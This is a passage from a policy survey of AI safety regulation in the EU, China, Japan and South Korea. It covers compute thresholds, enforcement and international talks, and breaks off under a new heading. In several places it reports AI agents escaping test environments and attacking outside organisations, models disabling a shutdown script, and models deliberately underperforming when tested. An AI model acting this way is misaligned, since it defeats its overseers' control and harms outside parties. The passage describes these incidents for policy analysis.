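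The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which puts it just over the line. If a modern graphics processor does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about three days. The threshold therefore covers many models well below the frontier.

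The threshold could also miss dangerous models. Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers or letting it reason for longer before it answers, and neither adds much to the training compute total. Reaching the threshold therefore creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it, but can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model it considers equally capable.

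The table lists the four main duties and some of what the accompanying code of practice adds. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the four duties.

| Duty | In the law | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Mitigate | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable |
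| Report | Tell the authorities about serious incidents without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Secure | Protect the model and the equipment that runs it | Guard against theft by insiders as well as outsiders |

Publishing a model's parameters does not exempt its developer from these duties. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date.

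Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

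The Act's rules on high-risk systems are separate from its rules on frontier models, though news reports often confuse the two. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, not on how capable it is, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can qualify. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties on frontier models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

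### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and order them to fix problems. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

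The office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents providers before the office, so the earlier date is more likely to be correct.

The Commission often mentions that it has sent more than 30 requests, but most of the first ones were probably about copyright rather than safety. Mondaq reports that more than 30 went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and asked about those summaries and copyright. A separate set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Arab48, however, says the 30 replies were about safety, so the split is not certain.

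Safety became more prominent after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked outside organisations. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

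Some newspapers called this an investigation. Virkkunen told ECO that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. By late November the Commission had announced no fine or restriction on any general-purpose model.

She also admitted that although the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, the Commission had learned of others from the press. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and they cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

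Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the office will not apply the rules to testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading is sensible, since the harm to a hacked company is the same whether or not the model was on sale. But it narrows an explicit exemption, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge it in court.

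The office may also have too few people. It has about 125 staff (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*), and only 36 of them work in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The whole British institute has slightly fewer staff than the office, but it has no law to enforce. Even with legal powers, the EU had to negotiate for months before its cybersecurity agency could test Anthropic's Mythos.

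The Commission is building its own secure test environments. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urge EU leaders to make the EU able to check those claims. Political pressure could also slow the office. When the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned the EU of "a very big price".

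### Research on the continent

CeSIA is one of several groups in Paris that work on severe risks. Another, SaferAI, assesses how well companies manage risk and has lobbied for active enforcement of the Act. These groups are small, but Paris is a very large centre of AI research. AI World's *The EU AI ecosystem 2023–2025* (2026) counts 891 pieces of AI research from Paris in 2025, about three times the 290 from Madrid, which ranked second in the EU. Paris also attracted about $3 billion of AI investment, three times as much as Munich. These figures cover AI as a whole, and very little of it may concern safety.

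The KIRA Center in Berlin works on policy. The city's best-known technical contribution to AI safety, in the broad sense, is an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers there published in 2015. It traces a neural network's answer back to the parts of the input that most influenced it. A doctor could use it to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis.

Zurich, which is outside the EU, is strong in the security of AI systems. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich published AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in the emails and web pages it reads. The US AI Safety Institute later used it in its own tests. ETH researchers also worked with colleagues in Sofia on COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks based on the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

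A small group at Charles University in Prague studies how AI systems interact with each other and with society. In 2025 its members wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with researchers in Toronto, Montreal and elsewhere. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over those roles, people could lose influence without any system seizing power. The paper is among the best-known descriptions of this kind of loss of control, and the researchers didn't need a frontier model or a large computer to write it.

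Few of these groups have reliable public figures for staff or output, so it is hard to say how large the continental community is.

### Does Europe regulate without doing the research?

Continental Europe does a lot of AI safety research, in the broad sense of the term. In the Georgetown count, Germany, France and Italy together have about two-fifths as many articles as the United States. German and Italian articles are of about average quality, judged by how often they are highly cited.

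Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) are more positive in *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, calling European work on ethics, explainability and risk governance world-leading. They wrote for an association that promotes European AI, which is a reason for some caution. But they also concede that skilled people leave for North America and Asia, and that European companies struggle to raise money once they start to grow.

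The claim is closer to the truth in the narrow sense. The organisations that led the most safety papers at the three big conferences are in Berkeley, Montreal and London. Mistral is the only EU company among the well-known signatories of the code, so researchers who want to study a frontier model inside the company that built it have few EU employers to choose from.

The EU has also looked beyond its borders for advice on severe risks. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the AI Office's lead scientific adviser is an Oxford professor, Alessandro Abate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs its 60-member Scientific Panel, was the first executive director of the Cambridge centre, and Bengio is a member. These appointments suggest that the EU depends on research communities that grew up elsewhere, but three people are a small sample, and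 any regulator would want advisers of their standing.

The founding groups in Oxford and Cambridge, DeepMind in London and Mila in Montreal all existed years before the EU proposed the AI Act in 2021. People who make the claim often imply that regulation drove the research away, but the rules cannot explain a gap that existed before they were written. Strict rules could still discourage companies from opening new laboratories on the continent.

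## How has China taken up AI safety?

Chinese officials now speak openly about loss of control over AI, and a substantial research community works on severe risks. But China's binding rules mostly cover content and services to the public, and its guidance on severe risks leaves developers much freedom. China also has several companies that build models near the frontier, which Britain and most of Europe lack, and many of these companies let anyone download their models.

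### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists distinguish AI safety, which is about harm that AI systems cause, from AI security, which is about protecting the systems from attackers. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) therefore translates *anquan* as "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning open. For the same reason, it was hard to express in Chinese that Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

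A single document about *anquan* can cover dangers that Western governments would usually assign to different departments. One example is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The table lists some of the risks in the framework.

| Risk | Example in the framework |
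|---|---|
| Political content | Unlawful information that threatens the state's ideological security |
| Bias | Algorithms that discriminate because of their design or training data |
| Cyber attack | Unskilled people launching complex attacks with plain-language instructions |
| Loss of control | Models that deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions |
| Supply | Foreign export controls that cut off chips and software |
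| Culture | Loss of cultural diversity |

The article *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, from the Korean news site OhmyNews, compares this list with the dangers the US Congress has been discussing. According to the article, the American debate is mainly about how powerful a model is. The Chinese framework covers the same dangers but adds many that have little to do with a model's power, such as "cognitive warfare" and the limits carbon targets place on AI.

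Because *anquan* has a wide meaning, a committee already responsible for cybersecurity could take on loss of control without a new law or agency. But the wide meaning also makes it easy to overestimate Chinese activity on severe risks. By 2024 several influential industry associations had projects or committees on AI *anquan*, but Concordia AI found that these dealt mainly with content and data security.

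### The research groups

Chinese researchers produced about six papers a month on the safety of frontier AI from spring to autumn 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year, according to a 2024 count by Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. The count included papers and preprints about large general-purpose models or models for scientific research, but not work on smaller models or on protecting AI systems from theft.

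At the later rate, China was producing about 180 papers a year on the safety of frontier models. The Georgetown count, which uses the broad sense of AI safety, implies about 2,100 Chinese articles in 2024 if output grew steadily. The two counts use different sources, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests less than a tenth of Chinese AI safety research was about frontier models.

Concordia AI also identified 11 key research groups, most of them at universities and most in Beijing or Shanghai. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three of the papers. Researchers listed in those positions usually guide the work. An earlier list had 13 groups, but its criteria were much easier to meet. Eight of the 11 groups had a leading researcher with a major honour, such as a best-paper award or nomination at a top conference. Those honours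 were for research in general, so they are only indirect evidence of the quality of the safety work.

Alignment was the most common subject in Concordia AI's count of Chinese AI safety research. Researchers at Tianjin University built tests for power-seeking and "self-awareness" in language models, and a team at Microsoft Research Asia studied the misuse of AI in chemistry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a benchmark that covers both harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Little of the work was on interpretability, partly because researchers often study it in models too small to be included in the count.

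Concordia AI published a new edition of its survey in July 2026, with an interactive website. By then much of the field's attention had moved to agents. TC260 had written a 90-page report on their risks, and Concordia AI devoted its forum at that month's World AI Conference to "frontier and agentic" safety. Yoshua Bengio and several Chinese experts spoke there about open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In October Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from reward hacking.

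Foreigners get much of their information about this community from Concordia AI, which also organises events for it and so has an interest in its success. But Concordia's 2024 count has explicit rules and a public database, so other researchers can check it.

### An association in place of an institute

In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association on the sidelines of the Paris summit. They presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute, but it doesn't test models itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, found that it mainly represented China in international discussions. The association also advises the government.

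The association's best-known experts already had influence. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s. In 2023 some senior Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit or signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Their involvement helped make the subject respectable in China. The British and American institutes then gave these experts a reason to want a Chinese body that could talk to the institutes.

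The association is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a separate agency, and each member keeps its independent identity. The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

Making the association a coalition suited Chinese politics. Several institutions could claim to lead on AI safety, and a coalition saved the government from choosing between them. The association has no power over developers, so it could not hinder economic growth. Its unclear relationship to the government probably helps, because its experts can talk to foreign institutes without committing the state, which usually prefers to discuss such matters at the United Nations.

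The association's Chinese name, roughly "China AI development and safety research network", lists development before safety. One of the industry ministry's two bodies in the association, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been included to advocate for development, or simply to provide administrative support.

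The Chinese association is a coalition, and Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. It concentrates on catastrophic risk, as the first British and American institutes did but many of the newer ones do not. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) concluded in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association faced obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence at home.

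Singer and colleagues expected the association to matter mainly by raising its members' standing. Two appointments offer some sign of this. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and one of the vice-chairs comes from another member institution. Both might have got these posts anyway, since their institutions were already prominent.

### From binding rules to company promises

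China has no general AI law. Experts were circulating unofficial drafts of one in 2024 and still were in October 2026. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but it created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter.

China's binding rules with the clearest prohibitions protect consumers. A regulation on AI services that imitate people completely bans offering minors a virtual partner or family member, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The government dropped other draft requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale.

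Official rules on loss of control are newer and vaguer. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. The duty to improve is hard to enforce unless someone decides how much improvement is enough. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which may do this. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

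TC260 works mostly through standards and guidance. Its new working group on AI safety first met on 31 March 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou, the chair, called on members to anticipate frontier risks and explore how countries could recognise each other's evaluations. His vice-chairs include people from the national cyber emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. The committee's priorities for the year range from agent safety to personal information, so the group has much other work besides any rules it might write on loss of control.

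The Safety Governance Framework has changed considerably over three annual editions. The first, in 2024, included AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control only as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The 2025 edition had much more about AI's effects on jobs. It also acknowledged that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but the only countermeasure it proposed was better assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this unsatisfying.

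By the 2026 edition, TC260 could cite real incidents. The document describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also mentions a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to raise its score, probably a reference to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

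An appendix sets out how organisations should manage agents. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves risky actions, and the organisation cancels an agent's credentials when retiring it. OhmyNews compares this to how a company manages employees. The framework also sorts risks into five grades and proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision and with some protection from liability.

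The framework's recommendations may carry more weight than a Western think tank's. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a data and technology centre belonging to the internet regulator among the drafters. National standards can turn the framework's ideas into more specific requirements, which industries then adapt into rules for companies.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs evaluations that companies register for. Ding's *ChinAI #351* described how CAICT opened a first round of safety and security assessments for 2026. Evaluations by CAICT and other members of the association test for politically unwelcome answers and for severe risks, such as a model advising someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear.

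Company promises have the least force, but one of them led the Beijing company Z.ai to delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. When Z.ai announced the model in August 2026, it said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. It gave only vetted security partners access to the most sensitive features. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

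The delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws, but it does not prevent misuse afterwards. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once they could download it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a dangerous model or repair its safeguards for every user. TC260 makes the same point about open models in its framework, but it also criticises closed ones because outsiders cannot easily check safeguards designed by a single company.

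Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face investigated the July attack using an earlier Z.ai model because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates models independently of their developers. It tracks the risk of misuse separately from the risk of loss of control. The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July. An August update reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

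Risk rose sharply soon after safeguards had improved, possibly because models became more capable faster than their safeguards got better. For example, if a model answers half as many harmful requests as its predecessor, but each answer is six times as useful to an attacker, the expected harm is 0.5 × 6 = 3 times as great. Part of the rise may also come from the method, if the new version measures risk differently. The finding about loss of control is easier to interpret because the May report compared loss of control with misuse on the same platform over the same period.

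### Is China converging on catastrophic risk?

Some observers think Chinese and Western views of severe AI risks are growing closer. Brian Tse told Reuters that experts in China and America "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements that support this view. MIRI has long been among the most worried organisations in the field, so it presumably would not count statements about biased algorithms as support. The Tsinghua CISS research centre notes that the heads of Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, have also begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluations.

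Chinese officials became more specific in September 2026. Wang Lihong of the internet regulator called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that two weeks later a foreign ministry spokesman urged governments to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control. TC260 commits in the new framework to studying common criteria for dealing with catastrophic risks.

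However, much of this concern is about American AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He may well be sincere, but fear of foreign models need not lead China to restrict its own.

The opposing view is that economic development and party control matter more to Beijing than AI safety. TC260's framework calls promoting innovation in AI the "first priority". According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, people in Chinese policy and industry were still mostly concerned with chip restrictions, filing models with the regulator and complying with content rules. Some asked why the United States should lead the discussion of AI safety when it had no basic federal law on the subject.

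CAICT's assessment of loss of control seems to support this view. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a comprehensive CAICT report on AI safety recognised that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely to happen soon. CAICT made that judgement before the incidents of summer 2026, so it might rank the risk higher now. People who worry most about loss of control would still not accept the ranking, because a low probability does not by itself justify a low priority if the harm would be extreme.

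The evidence on safeguards is more worrying. CAICT, a Chinese state institute, tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient protection against misuse for cyber attacks. It has little reason to exaggerate the problem, so its finding is stronger evidence than similar criticism from abroad. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls those systems a serious and growing threat. But its subject is US national security, and it would presumably call a very capable Chinese model a threat even if the safeguards were good.

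Researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American models have done the same, so this does not show that Chinese developers are unusually careless.

Party control may be compatible with concern about severe risk, because a government that wants authority over everything has its own reasons to fear software that nobody controls. In a commentary for the regulator's website, which China Daily summarised, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said the 2025 framework was meant to protect the long-term survival of humanity as well as national security and social stability.

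Development goals are a more serious obstacle. So far, the government has mostly asked developers to take precautions that cost them little, and in the clearest case of a Chinese release being delayed for safety, the developer, Z.ai, chose the delay itself. Britain and the United States do little better by this measure. The agent safety standard will be a better test of China's intentions, because it will be mandatory and could require expensive precautions.

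### The World AI Conference and a global AI body

China uses the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July, to present its ideas on AI governance to other countries. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, where China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The China AI Safety and Development Association hosted the conference's first plenary on safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found detailed safety proposals in the conference's action plan, but no clear account of how to carry them out.

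Singer and colleagues had suggested judging the World AI Conference (WAIC) by how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether they made concrete commitments. There has been progress on the first measure, since President Xi attended for the first time in 2026, but commitments have been slower to come. Participants also had more immediate concerns. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry working out how to build AI with limited computing power.

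The proposed body is now called the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it at an Asia-Pacific summit in 2025, when details were still sparse, and in September 2026 TC260 described it as an authoritative and open platform for cooperation. China says it wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI, so it is unclear how the UN and the new organization would divide the work. A body of its own would also give China a forum where it helps write the rules.

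In August 2026 the White House was drafting a plan to make countries choose a side in the AI competition and stay out of Beijing's framework, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The next month, TC260 listed a right not to be forced to take sides as one of its principles for trustworthy AI. Many developing countries use technology from both the US and China and would probably welcome that principle, though it has little to do with whether AI can be trusted.

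### Talks with the United States

The table lists the main steps in official talks on AI between the two governments.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva for the first talks on AI |
| Later in 2024 | The two countries agree on human control over nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing, and the two presidents agree to start a dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree to set up a channel for serious AI incidents |
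| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss human control of AI |

The Geneva talks went badly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to relax its export controls. An analyst in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) believed that Beijing had mainly used such meetings to gather information. The broad meaning of *anquan* may also explain why the Chinese side raised export controls. TC260 now classes them as a safety risk, so a Chinese official could consider them relevant to a safety meeting.

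It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the agreement on nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats it as a product of the talks, but the Carnegie Endowment says the talks failed to deliver meaningful progress. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

When the American and Chinese governments agreed to resume talks, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. This is awkward for China because many Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, which anyone can download, including criminal groups. An agreement that applied this aim literally would restrict these releases.

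Chinese experts offered their own proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested narrow ones, such as technical exchanges on evaluation. She also worried that China or the United States might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that any exchange had to be mutual, because China would not accept rules set by the United States alone.

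For months little seemed to happen. Shortly before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that details were scant and trust was low. He recalled that earlier efforts had turned into airings of grievances or stopped because of unrelated disputes. Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit produced the agreement on an incident channel. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI.

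An incident channel would address Xiao's worry. If an American agent attacked a Chinese hospital by accident, a quick warning could keep Beijing from treating it as an act of war. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* that both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share and probably hire technical staff to handle the reports. Even a strict reporting rule would miss incidents that the companies had not noticed.

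American critics doubt that China will do more than talk. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith unless the United States puts maximum pressure on it through export controls. He may be right that China would concede more if it fell further behind. But the controls are also one of China's main complaints, and tightening them could end the talks if Beijing resents the pressure more than it wants a deal.

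By 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. That would be a change, since China is not part of the Network's work on common methods. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be the obvious Chinese partners.

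After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency published a more general remark by Xi, who called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement Bessent described would go well beyond the one on nuclear weapons, but his account is so far the main evidence for it.

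Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, which makes American support for a Chinese-led global body very unlikely. Officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel at the time of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two presidents are next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

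## What have Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India made of it?

Of these four countries, only South Korea has a law that puts safety duties on developers of frontier models, and the law's criteria are so narrow that it may not yet cover any model. Japan, Singapore and India rely mainly on voluntary guidance. All four have a public body to test AI or study its risks, as Britain does, but their governments put more effort into spreading the use of AI than into restraining its development.

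### Japan

Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025. It consists of principles and instructions to the government, and White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* notes that it has no monetary penalties. The government deliberately left out strict rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Japan had been slow to adopt and invest in AI, and ministers wanted Japan to become the "most AI-friendly country" in the world.

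The Act asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalty for refusing. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the companies involved. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply. Voluntary compliance may work better in Japan than elsewhere, because large Japanese companies are used to following informal guidance from ministries. But most frontier models come from Californian developers, which have fewer ties to those ministries and less reason to follow their guidance.

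The Act also requires a national plan. The cabinet approved the first one in December 2025, a few days after the government adopted guidelines for developers and users. By July 2026 the government thought AI agents had changed the situation so much that it wrote another. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) is mostly about adoption. It describes an AI service for 180,000 government employees and plans for AI in factories, long-term care and regions short of workers.

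The plan's chapter on governance puts more emphasis on risks, including chains of malfunctions that cause large failures, confusion over who is responsible for an agent's actions, and cyber attacks that agents carry out on their own. The government promises to hire technical staff for Japan's AI Safety Institute, have it evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and make sure ministries act on the results. It will also keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act. Those reviews could lead to binding duties, though the plan does not commit to any.

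Japan has gone further on severe risks in its diplomacy. As chair of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should look for risks such as models that help with biological weapons or copy themselves. Few of these developers are Japanese, so an international code was probably a better way to reach them than a domestic law without penalties.

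A few small groups in Japan work on alignment. In March 2023 Araya, a Tokyo company founded by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, and Conjecture, a London start-up, held a conference to introduce Japanese researchers to the field. The AI Alignment Network, a Japanese non-profit, started later that year and helped run an international conference on technical AI safety in Tokyo in 2024. AI Safety Tokyo runs a study group in English. These groups have stayed close to the agenda of researchers in Berkeley and London. There is little sign that they influenced the AI Promotion Act, whose main purpose was economic growth.

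### South Korea's computing threshold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's requirements into three tracks. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with AI, operators of "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields must manage the risks, and developers of frontier models have separate safety duties.

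The duties on frontier models are in Article 32. A system has to meet three conditions before they apply, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026):

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

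The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. By the same rule of thumb as before, a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would just reach it:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

A cluster of 100,000 modern processors would take about a month to do that much computation and about three days to reach the EU threshold.

The EU can also designate models below its threshold, whereas South Korea's threshold is a strict minimum. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train is exempt in South Korea, however dangerous its capabilities.

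*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. A lack of computing power is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the largest developers already had enough processors to perform 10²⁶ operations in weeks. Officials may not have known how much computing each model had used, or they may have thought that none threatened serious and widespread harm. The second view has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

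South Korean officials described the safety requirements as a world first. That is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties on models with systemic risk had already begun in August 2025.

### A year without fines

A South Korean company that neglects its duties under Article 32 first receives an order to correct the problem. If it ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The EU's maximum fine for the provider of a frontier model is at least 750 times as large.

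Even that small fine is mostly on hold. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that for at least a year the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The law's duties still apply during this grace period, so a company that does nothing to meet them is already breaking the law.

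Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, argues that the government should phase in enforcement and raise the fines, because the current maximum means little to a large company. But in a December 2025 survey she cites, 98% of 101 South Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready for the Act. Raising the fines without clarifying the Act's vague duties would hurt these companies most. A maximum based on turnover, like the EU's, would avoid much of that problem.

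### What South Korea took from the EU

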